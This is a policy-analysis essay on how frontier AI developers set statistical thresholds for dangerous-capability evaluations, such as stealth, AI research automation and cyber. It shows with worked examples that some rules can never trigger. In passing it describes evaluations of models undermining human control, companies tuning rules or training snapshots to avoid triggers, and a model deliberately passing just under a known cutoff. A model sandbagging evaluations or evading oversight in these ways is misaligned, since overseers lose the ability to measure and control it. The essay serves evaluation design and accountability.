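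Google argues that a model needs both basic awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans to cause severe harm in this way. If a policy therefore required scores significantly above 50% on both suites before raising an alarm, no model could trigger it, even by passing all 11 awareness tasks, because even a perfect score on the stealth suite would not be significantly above 50%.

Google ran each of these four stealth challenges 50 times. That is plenty for an alarm that covers only these tasks, but not enough to show that a model is incapable of other kinds of stealth.

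These tasks have become more important since Google published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. That version introduced "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but less than severe, or that arise at a lower capability. One of these levels covers stealth and situational awareness, and Google will periodically assess the misalignment risk of any model that reaches it. A model reaches this level if Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control, so Google has to show that the model is safe to keep it below the level. But the framework defines alert thresholds only for the critical levels, and it gives no score for this one.

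### Anthropic's thresholds for Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic published more of its numbers. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists evaluations for two levels of autonomy. The lower level, a checkpoint, is the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The higher level, AI R&D-4, is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

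| Evaluation | Threshold | Claude Opus 4.5 | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 hard software problems | more than 50%, averaged over 10 trials | 21 solved | no |
| Speeding up low-level code | 100 times faster | 252 times (best), average also above 100 | yes |
| Speeding up language model training | 4 times faster | 16.5 times | yes |
| Building tools for a weaker model | score of 0.9 | 0.975 (best), average below 0.9 | best run only |
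| Writing a compiler | 90% of test cases | 94% of basic cases, 69% of complex ones | basic cases only |
| Collection of small research tasks | 0.6 | 0.604 | yes |
| Survey of 18 staff | half say it can replace a junior researcher, or median productivity of 3 times normal | none say so, median of 2 times | no |

The 45 software problems can easily trigger their threshold. Anthropic took them from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that would take an engineer more than an hour. A model would exceed the threshold by solving 23 problems in a single trial, or by averaging more than 22.5 over 10 trials. If Anthropic had demanded 95% confidence about problems of this kind in general, the model would have needed to solve about 29 of the 45. A model with a true success rate of 70% would do so more than 80% of the time, so the stricter rule would still have been usable. If the claim concerned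 only these 45 problems, all 450 runs would count, and an average of about 24.3 would have been enough for the same confidence.

The actual score of 21 doesn't show that the model is below 50% either. The upper bound on its true success rate is about 60%, and the model would have had to score 16 or lower to show with confidence that its rate was below 50%. But the outcome made little difference, because the main consequence of reaching the checkpoint was that Anthropic aimed to have its ASL-3 security standard in place by then, and it was already releasing Claude Opus 4.5 under that standard.

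On the collection of small research tasks, Anthropic says that a score below 0.6 would let it confidently rule out AI R&D-4, while a higher score would call for closer scrutiny. The model scored 0.604, which is too close to the threshold to mean much. If the tasks were pass-or-fail with equal weights, it would take about 40,000 of them to distinguish a score of 60.4% from a true rate of 60% with 95% confidence. Anthropic's tasks allow partial credit and have different weights, so the number would differ, but no collection of research projects is that large. The threshold still worked as a cautious rule for deciding when to look harder, because a closer look doesn't require confidence that 0.604 is really above 0.6.

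On the tool-building task, the best run crossed the threshold of 0.9 but the average did not, so a rule must specify which of the two counts. Anthropic generally considers the highest score among the model versions it tested. This makes an alarm more likely, which is a sensible precaution when testing what the model can do at its best. But its thresholds for other tasks sometimes use an average and sometimes a best result, and a developer that chose between them after testing could change the verdict.

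For the survey, Anthropic recruited 18 technical staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest internal users of its coding tool, and each spent over two hours testing the model on their own work. Anthropic treats AI R&D-4 as ruled out if fewer than half believe the model can completely automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of its productivity boost is below 3 times. Nine people saying yes to the automation question would therefore have prevented clearance. To be 95% confident that fewer than half of a much larger group of such users would say yes, Anthropic would have needed no more than five of the 18 to say yes. None said yes, so the result satisfies either standard.

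The productivity part of the survey is less clear-cut. The median estimate was a 100% improvement, or twice the normal output, but the mean was 220%. If "3×" means three times the normal output, the mean would have crossed the threshold at 3.2 times. Extreme answers have little effect on a median, so up to eight of the 18 respondents could have reported a fiftyfold boost without changing the verdict. Using the median guards against wild guesses, but it could also hide a real gain if a few people discover a way of working with the model that the others haven't tried.

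### What happened when the model crossed them

Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.5 had "roughly reached" its benchmark thresholds for ruling out AI R&D-4, and that most of its tests of AI research skill were no longer useful for that purpose. It then relied on the survey and on staff's impressions of how the model handled long, complex projects. An internal team critiqued the assessment, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made the final decision that the model had not reached AI R&D-4.

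This decision is reasonable because the thresholds concern short, well-defined tasks, while a junior researcher also has to work with colleagues, choose sensible goals and keep a project going for weeks. A model can therefore excel at the tasks and still be unable to do the job. Anthropic designed the thresholds to rule out the capability in weak models, so crossing them was never meant to prove that a model has it.

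A weaker argument is that the model "just barely reached" the thresholds instead of greatly exceeding them, which Anthropic finds noteworthy. That is true of the score of 0.604, but the model's best speedup of low-level code was two and a half times the threshold, and its speedup of language model training was four times the threshold. A developer that wants to treat narrow and wide crossings differently should define in advance the margin that separates them.

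If every new model crosses a threshold of this sort, developers can no longer use the test to clear a model. A low score is still arithmetically possible, but no plausible frontier model will get one. Researchers call such a test saturated. It fails in the opposite way to the four-task evaluation, which never triggers its threshold, but the practical effect can be similar. A threshold that every model crosses also gives the developer no information about the model, and people soon begin to decide by other means.

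Anthropic responded by making the threshold matter less. If a model had reached AI R&D-4, the company would have been required to argue in writing that the model doesn't pose unacceptable risks from misaligned goals. Anthropic promised to write a report of that standard for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model reaches the level, so the safeguard would apply even if the test couldn't trigger. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had published a pilot report of this kind a month earlier and judged the risk from Anthropic's deployed models "very low, but not fully negligible".

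The Claude Opus 4.5 system card describes many tests of cyberattack capability but no threshold. Anthropic's policy contained none at any level, so no score on those tests could have triggered a commitment, however many tasks they included. The company set no threshold because it was unsure whether a single cyberattack could be catastrophic, which it defined as causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It promised to keep testing and to add safeguards as needed.

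### Thresholds in 2026

Anthropic has continued in this direction. *Section 2*, a summary of its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, explains that under the policy adopted in February 2026, Anthropic must discuss how a new model affects its last risk report if the model is "significantly more capable". That criterion is itself a threshold, and deciding whether a model has crossed it takes judgement. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 therefore discusses how the biological and AI research results change Anthropic's most recent risk report.

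Some decisions now rest on a comparison with an earlier model. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. It judges that the model poses no more risk in this area than Claude Mythos 5, and gives it the same ASL-3 protections as Claude Opus 4.8. Such a rule needs no absolute score, but any mistake in assessing the earlier model carries over to the new one. Increases in danger too small to notice between one model and the next can also add up to a large increase over several models.

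Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has at least one numerical threshold. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic words its threshold for AI research as "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration", but the risk report, according to SiliconANGLE, sets the level of concern at "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic judged that it had not reached this point but was less confident than before. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this is partly because the company's clearest evaluations are saturated and no longer register improvements.

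A doubling in the pace of progress is hard to detect quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's progress used to add 10 points a year to some index and now adds 20. If the measured gain over any period has a standard error of 3 points, it must exceed the old trend by about 4.9 points to be significant at the 5% level. The excess grows by 10 points a year, so this takes about six months. In that time the company would make as much progress as it used to make in a year. There is also only one company to measure and no control group, so someone has to estimate how fast it would have advanced without AI.

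Google's corresponding critical level has no number and applies when a model has been used to speed up AI development so that progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The "holistic assessment" of AI research in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration but some automation of individual components, with humans still involved. Readers could disagree about whether a 30% speedup is substantial. Anthropic's "doubling" rules out that disagreement, although people can still argue about the measurement.

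Both companies have also reworded a threshold in a way that affected the verdict. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for a time Google couldn't rule out that the model had reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro later did significantly better on LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, and showed no significant change on a virology troubleshooting test. Yet it didn't reach the alert threshold, because Google had revised its framework in between. Google considers the new framework better calibrated to real-world harm, and it kept safeguards as a precaution.

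The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. The possibility of significant uplift would arguably have been enough to meet the old one. The change may be justified, since a threshold that existing models cross without disaster might have been too low. But a difference between verdicts from before and after the change would reflect the new wording more than the models.

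Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026, and further revisions are likely. In the latest version, alert thresholds can draw on expert assessments and other information as well as evaluation results. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google decides that its risks are acceptable and its capabilities are still far from the critical level, Google may update the threshold as part of its response. The framework's description of risk assessment includes no pass mark, significance test or confidence level, and Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

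OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is different because it describes something the model can do. Park reports that GPT-6 Astra reached it by showing that it could find unknown flaws and develop new exploits across well-protected systems without human guidance. When a threshold depends on whether a model can do something at all, a few verified successes can be enough to meet it. A small test suite can therefore trigger this kind of threshold, although having few tasks still makes it hard to show that a model falls below the threshold.

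The law can be more exact about quantities that companies can look up. In a policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommends rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It also suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, if dangerous models become cheaper to train. The proposal defines catastrophic risk in line with California's SB 53, as a "foreseeable and material risk". That definition doesn't specify what success rate on a set of hacking tasks is too high. Someone still has to choose the threshold, the number of tasks and the confidence required, and a court or regulator would need those choices in writing to check them.

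### Can expert judgement be an empty rule?

A developer could reply that thresholds only mark when experts should look more closely. Experts can respond to any result, including four passes out of four, so there is always at least one possible result that could trigger a policy that leaves the decision to them.

In three recent cases, judgement made a company more cautious. When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, it based the conclusion on a few days of evaluations and on expert assessments. It later found that Astra did meet the threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". According to Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, it cited recent cybersecurity incidents, which no list of tasks written beforehand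 would have contained. Google's experts counted two doubtful passes that a strict scoring rule would have thrown out.

But experts being able to respond to any result doesn't show that they would. If nobody has written down which scores would change the decision, an outsider can't calculate how often the policy would miss a dangerous model or raise a false alarm. The outsider also can't tell whether the experts weighed the score or would have reached the same conclusion whatever it was. For example, Anthropic was prepared to rule out AI R&D-4 for Claude Opus 4.5 if the model scored below the thresholds, and it still ruled out AI R&D-4 after the model crossed most of them. The benchmark scores were supposed to count heavily in the decision, but they didn't determine it. The conclusion may well have been correct, since none of the 18 heavy users thought the model could replace a junior researcher.

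Some outsiders can check such a judgement. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and published its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the non-public evidence the reviewers had, including five passages missing from a public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. With that access, reviewers can find gaps in an argument that no calculation would reveal. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand an outside audit of the risk reports, although it hasn't yet done so, according to The Next Web.

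These reviews happen after the developer has seen the results. A reviewer can judge whether the experts' reasons support their conclusion, but can't observe what they would have concluded from a different score. So the objection refutes the claim that these policies can never trigger, but it doesn't justify leaving the trigger unstated, because experts can commit to some responses in advance and keep their discretion over the rest.

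Google's 13 end-to-end challenges would be a natural place to do this. Google could require its experts to report "cannot rule out" after even one success and leave every further decision to them. A model that could solve 20% of such challenges would trigger that rule about 95% of the time, and one that could solve 10% would trigger it 75% of the time. A model that could solve only 1% would still trigger it 12% of the time, which would lead to some unnecessary safeguards or further testing.

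## What should be checked before any data are collected?

Because its 13 challenges have few possible scores, Google could go through each score and commit its experts to a response before running the challenges. Any developer with a small evaluation can do the same in a few minutes. This section uses the earlier example of ten pass-or-fail tasks and an 80% threshold, with one run of each task and a 5% significance level.

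### Ten tasks, eleven scores

The developer begins by writing down the whole rule. Suppose it promises to add safeguards if an exact one-sided test shows that the model's true success rate is above 80%, and to record the model as cleared if the opposite test shows that the rate is below 80%. If neither test is conclusive, it will release the model as planned. To make the rule usable, the developer would also need to define a pass, decide what happens if a task turns out to be broken, and specify whether a p-value of exactly 5% is low enough. Gekker and colleagues advise deciding even earlier whether experts will interpret the result or an automatic procedure will turn it into a verdict.

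Next, the developer lists every attainable score and applies the rule to each.

| Tasks passed | p-value for "above 80%" | p-value for "below 80%" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | undecided |
| 9 | 37.6% | 89.3% | undecided |
| 8 | 67.8% | 62.4% | undecided |
| 7 | 87.9% | 32.2% | undecided |
| 6 | 96.7% | 12.1% | undecided |
| 5 | 99.4% | 3.3% | clear |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.6% | clear |
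| 0–3 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | clear |

No score would trigger the threshold, and scores from zero to five passes would clear the model. Since an undecided result also leads to release, none of the eleven possible scores would lead to extra safeguards.

The developer then calculates how often the rule would be wrong at several true success rates. The rule never triggers the threshold, so it raises no false alarms but misses every dangerous model, and it has no minimum detectable effect. It is better at clearing models. It would wrongly clear a model with a true success rate of exactly 80% only 3.3% of the time, and would correctly clear one at 50% about 62% of the time. A model needs a true rate of about 42% or lower to have an 80% chance of clearance.

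The last step is to mark the points at which the remaining tasks can't change the verdict. The trigger is settled before the first run, because no set of results can reach it. Clearance is settled by the fifth failure, which guarantees it, or the sixth pass, which rules it out. A model with an 80% chance of passing each task reaches one of these two points after 7.4 tasks on average.

The whole check fits in a few lines of pseudocode, where `rule` is the written rule turned into a function.

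```
for x in 0..n:
    verdict[x] = rule(x)          # "trigger", "clear" or "undecided"

for v in ("trigger", "clear"):
    if no x has verdict[x] == v:
        print("no score leads to", v)

for p in the chosen true success rates:
    for v in ("trigger", "clear", "undecided"):
        chance[v, p] = sum of C(n, x) * p^x * (1 - p)^(n - x)
                       over every x with verdict[x] == v

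detectable = lowest p above the threshold at which
             the chance of "trigger" is at least 0.80, or none

for done in 0..n:
    for passed in 0..done:
        if verdict[x] is the same for every x
           from passed to passed + n - done:
            print("settled after", done, "tasks and", passed, "passes")
```

The same code can check a raw-score cutoff, a Wilson bound or a Bayesian rule. The check is safest when it uses the function that will analyse the real results, in case that function doesn't quite match the written policy.

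### When simulation has to replace counting

A computer can check every outcome if there aren't too many. If the ten tasks have different weights, the developer has to check every pattern of passes and failures, but there are only 2¹⁰, or 1,024. With five runs of each task, there are 6¹⁰ combinations of scores, or about 60 million. With partial credit on a continuous scale, the outcomes can't all be listed. Even when they can be, the developer may not be able to calculate their probabilities, which can happen when tasks resemble each other or when testers choose each task in response to the last result.

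In those cases the developer has to simulate the evaluation by assuming a true success rate and an amount of variation between tasks, generating several thousand artificial sets of results, running the real analysis on each, and counting how often each verdict occurs. The developer then repeats this for other success rates and amounts of variation.

As well as running simulations, the developer should enter full marks on every run into the analysis by hand. If this doesn't trigger the threshold, and better scores never make a trigger less likely, no result can trigger it. Simulations alone can't prove this, because if none of 10,000 simulated evaluations triggers the threshold, the developer can conclude only that the chance of a trigger is probably below 0.03% under the simulation's assumptions (by the rule of three).

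Some methods, such as Student's t-test, can fail on a perfect result. The t-test divides by a measure of the spread of the scores, which is zero if all ten are perfect. Some software then stops with an error, although nine perfect scores and one of 0.99 would easily trigger the threshold, so a few near-perfect results are worth trying too.

### Four repairs and their costs

The developer could write four more tasks, accept a higher significance level, lower the threshold to 70%, or add safeguards unless the model is clearly below 80%. The table shows how likely each version is to trigger for models with different true success rates.

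| Design | Scores that trigger | Model at 50% | Model at 80% | Model at 90% | Model at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 14 tasks | 14 | under 0.1% | 4.4% | 23% | 49% |
| Significance level of 11% | 10 | 0.1% | 10.7% | 35% | 60% |
| Threshold of 70% | 10 | 0.1% | 10.7% | 35% | 60% |
| Safeguards unless cleared | 6–10 | 38% | 97% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

Writing four more tasks lets the developer keep the original threshold and significance level, but it does little to catch dangerous models. Only a perfect score triggers the threshold, and a model with a true rate of 90% achieves one just 23% of the time. Catching that model 80% of the time would take about 80 tasks, because 90% is so close to the threshold. The extra tasks help more with clearing models. The developer can now clear a model that passes eight or fewer of the 14, which raises the chance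 of clearing a model with a true rate of 50% from 62% to 79%.

Raising the significance level and lowering the threshold produce the same trigger, ten passes out of ten, but support different claims. A developer that raises the significance level can still claim that the model is above 80%, though with a larger risk of error, while one that lowers the threshold can claim only that the model is above 70%. Lowering the threshold also makes clearance harder, because a model can then be cleared only if it passes at most four tasks, and the chance of clearing a 50% model drops to 38%. Lowering the threshold makes sense if a 70% model is dangerous enough to act on. If it isn't, the policy's threshold no longer matches the danger that the developer is worried about.

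Only the reversed default reliably catches dangerous models with the existing ten tasks, but it also gives unnecessary safeguards to 38% of models with a true pass rate of 50%. Adding tasks lowers that share to 13% with 20 tasks and 5% with 30. With 30 tasks, the developer can clear any model that passes 19 or fewer, and a model with a true pass rate of 80% still gets safeguards 97% of the time.

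A developer who can't write 30 tasks for every model could use the ten as a screen and write more only if a model passes six or more. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that INESIA, the French institute for AI evaluation, similarly recommends starting with lightweight tests to find out whether there is anything to investigate in more depth. The original ten-task rule would be useless as a screen because it would never trigger further testing.

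### Letting the costs choose the cutoff

The 5% significance level has no special justification for dangerous capabilities. Gekker and colleagues describe the harm an evaluation can do by missing a dangerous capability or by being too strict. After a miss, the developer may make a decision with serious consequences. An evaluation that is too strict leads to unnecessary restrictions, and people may have stopped trusting it by the time a real danger appears. A developer can roughly estimate both harms and use the estimates to set the significance level.

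Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model passes 90% of such tasks, an acceptable one passes 50%, and the two are equally likely beforehand. After x passes out of ten, the odds that the model is dangerous are

1.8ˣ × 0.2¹⁰⁻ˣ.

The odds that the model is dangerous are about 357 to 1 after ten passes, 40 to 1 after nine and 4.4 to 1 after eight. After seven passes, the odds are about 2 to 1 that it is acceptable. Let M be the loss from missing a dangerous model and F the loss from a false alarm. The expected loss from doing nothing is M times the probability that the model is dangerous, and the expected loss from acting is F times the probability that it is acceptable. The developer should therefore act when the odds of danger are greater than F/M.

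| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Passes needed to trigger | False alarms at 50% | Misses at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 10 | 0.1% | 65% |
| 1 | 8 | 5.5% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 6 | 38% | 0.2% |

Under these assumptions, waiting for a perfect score makes sense only if a false alarm is at least 40 times as bad as a miss. The original rule, which never triggers, makes sense only if a false alarm is more than 357 times as bad. Few developers would defend either position in public, but those who choose 5% out of habit adopt one without noticing. The reversed default, which triggers at six passes, is the best rule if a miss is between about 18 and 165 times as bad as a false alarm.

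These costs may be impossible to measure, but a rough estimate can be enough because each additional pass multiplies the odds of danger by nine. A developer that gets the cost ratio wrong by a factor of nine changes the cutoff by only one task. The same applies to the starting odds. If only one model in ten is dangerous, every cutoff in the table rises by one pass, and no score in the top row triggers the threshold.

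The choice of 50% as the true pass rate of an acceptable model matters more. The original test limits false alarms to 5% for a model with a true pass rate of exactly 80%, though a false alarm about such a model does little harm because the developer's own policy treats 80% as the edge of danger. A rule that triggers at eight passes does the least expected harm if the two mistakes are equally bad and acceptable models typically have a true pass rate of 50%, even though its significance level is 68% by the original test's standard.

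### The case for dropping significance tests

Weighing misses against false alarms doesn't require a significance test, and many Bayesian statisticians would skip the test. They would start with a prior over every possible success rate, rather than just two kinds of model, and update it with the results. With a uniform prior, the probability that the true rate is above 80% is 91% after ten passes, 68% after nine, 38% after eight, 16% after seven and 5% after six. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, however far the model is from the threshold, the developer should act when this probability exceeds 1 in 11, or 9%, so seven passes are enough.

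A Bayesian analysis counts nine passes as stronger evidence than six, whereas the original rule treats both as undecided. It can also include other evidence, such as an uplift trial or the results of earlier models.

But a Bayesian rule can also be impossible to trigger. If the developer requires a 95% probability that the model's true pass rate is above 80%, ten passes out of ten give only 91%. A sceptical prior has the same effect. Suppose the developer thinks that only one model in 10,000 has a true pass rate of 90% and the rest have a rate of 50%. After a perfect score, the probability of danger is still only 3.4%, so if a false alarm is as bad as a missed danger, no score triggers the threshold. A company that evaluates its own product has an interest in believing that danger is unlikely.

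A significance test's error limit holds whatever anyone believed beforehand, which is an advantage if the test can trigger. The ten-task rule, however, keeps its false alarms below 5% only by never raising an alarm. A developer can combine the approaches by choosing the cutoff based on a prior and how bad each kind of error would be, and then publishing how often that cutoff would trigger at each true rate. Readers who reject the prior can still judge the rule by those figures.

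### Tuning the rule to a wanted answer

The same calculations can help someone design an evaluation that is unlikely to trigger its threshold. Suppose a company expects its new model to pass about 90% of the tasks and doesn't want to trigger the threshold. It could choose 14 tasks, an 80% threshold and the customary 5% significance level. Each choice looks reasonable, but together they give the company a 77% chance of avoiding the trigger. A private trial run on similar tasks would make the company's forecast of the pass rate more reliable.

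A company can also keep the rule fixed and change the model. In a post on the Alignment Forum, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises this concern about Anthropic's system card for Claude 4. According to the post, Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many snapshots of the model during training and used the results to steer the training towards passing them. nostalgebraist suspects an unstated rule that this process continues until the model passes enough evaluations. If so, the released model is bound to pass most of them.

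That criticism concerns tests of misalignment, but capability tests have a similar problem. In the ten-task example, a model at 80% has a 3.3% chance of being cleared by luck. If a company tests 20 snapshots, all at 80% and with independent results, the chance that at least one is cleared is 49%. The snapshots of a real model would probably give similar results on the same tasks, which would make that chance lower.

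Pre-registration limits how much a developer can change its decision rule after seeing the results. Before the first run, the developer deposits a dated copy of the rule that it can't edit later. It then can't quietly raise the threshold after a high score, drop inconvenient tasks, or switch from the best run to the average. Anthropic did something like this when it registered two warning signs before the Claude Opus 4.5 uplift trial.

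But a registered rule can still have an empty trigger region, and the company may have tuned the rule before registering it. The registration should therefore include the table of verdicts, the number of snapshots the company will test, and any trial runs already done. Someone with no stake in the release should check the table while there is still time to change the design. The registration can also include a rule for treating doubtful passes. Google had to decide this for two of its cyber challenges after seeing the transcripts.

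Gekker and colleagues likewise want developers to agree on thresholds during the design phase, because disputes do more damage once the results are in. They say a good threshold should be reasonably convenient to measure, correspond closely to the threat, and allow experts to agree on whether a result exceeds it. The ten-task rule meets the last criterion trivially, because no possible result exceeds its threshold. The list therefore needs a fourth criterion, that at least one attainable result exceeds the threshold.

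### What recent guidance asks for

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly advises evaluators to balance statistical power against their budget when choosing the number of items and trials. The guide, written by an international network of AI institutes whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, notes that the number of test items affects power and that evaluators can assess this with a power analysis. But it is about running existing automated tests. It leaves out uplift studies, building new evaluations, interpreting results, and testing AI agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to agent tests. Short evaluations and decision rules fall mostly in the areas it omits.

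INESIA comes closest to asking whether an evaluation can trigger its threshold. AISI reports that INESIA wants evaluators with limited resources to establish first what decision their work will inform, for whom, and "what results would actually change the next step". Under the original ten-task rule, no result would change it.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for reporting AI evaluations and applies it to 635 benchmarks. For the median benchmark, the available documentation filled only 10.7% of the fields. The framework lists pre-registration as part of an evaluation's design, but the cards leave commitments made before a run to separate registration systems. The cards include only items likely to appear in published documents, because evaluators have tended not to adopt formats that demand more. A card could include a table of verdicts if developers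 began to publish such tables.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) gives recommendations for designing, running and reporting safety evaluations, which it defines as measures of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm rather than of specific capabilities. A developer can use the same check for a limit on harmful responses, because the arithmetic is the same. Under Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, researchers should state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail, and count both harmful answers and needless refusals as failures. A capability evaluation can likewise report both missed dangers and false alarms.

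AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) sets out the practices that the institute considers most urgent. AISI hopes to help establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, and doesn't want to impose requirements on developers. A check for empty regions would suit a voluntary standard, since it takes almost no effort and requires no access to the model.

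Governments may also need the numbers. California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they manage severe risks and gives public bodies a role in verifying those disclosures. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, lists the level of detail in companies' frameworks among the choices California has to make early. If a framework contains no decision rule, officials can check that the company ran its evaluations, but not whether any result could have led it to act.

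### What to publish with each threshold

A scaling policy (also called a frontier AI safety framework) could give the necessary information in a short table, such as this one for the ten-task evaluation with the reversed default.

| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model's success rate on tasks of this kind, with the stated tools and time limits |
| Design | 10 tasks, one run each, treated as independent |
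| Threshold | 80% |
| Rule | Add safeguards unless the model passes five or fewer |
| Chance of safeguards | 38% for a model at 50%, 97% at 80%, 99.8% at 90% |
| Assumed costs | A miss is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm |
| Discretion | Experts may add safeguards after any score but may not remove them |
| History | Date of registration and all earlier versions |

The claim attached to a threshold should be checked as carefully as the numbers. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, argues that readers should treat AI evaluations like laboratory experiments and ask which claims the measurements support. For example, a model's ability to find errors planted in a published laboratory protocol is not direct evidence that it can help a person work out why a real experiment failed. Defining the threshold in terms of finding planted errors, rather than "biological capability",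 avoids inviting that inference.

A threshold's history matters because thresholds change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two updated thresholds. A developer could also publish the verdicts its last few models would have received under both the old and the new wording. Readers could then tell whether a better verdict came from a safer model or a change in the threshold.

Secrecy is a weak reason to leave most of this out, because the table contains no tasks. AISI also reports that the Canadian AI safety institute argues for as much transparency as possible while withholding sensitive details such as biological or cyber datasets. The exact cutoff is a harder case, because a model that learned it could deliberately pass only five tasks. A developer worried about this can give the cutoff to an outside reviewer before the evaluation and publish it once that set of tasks is no longer in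 use.
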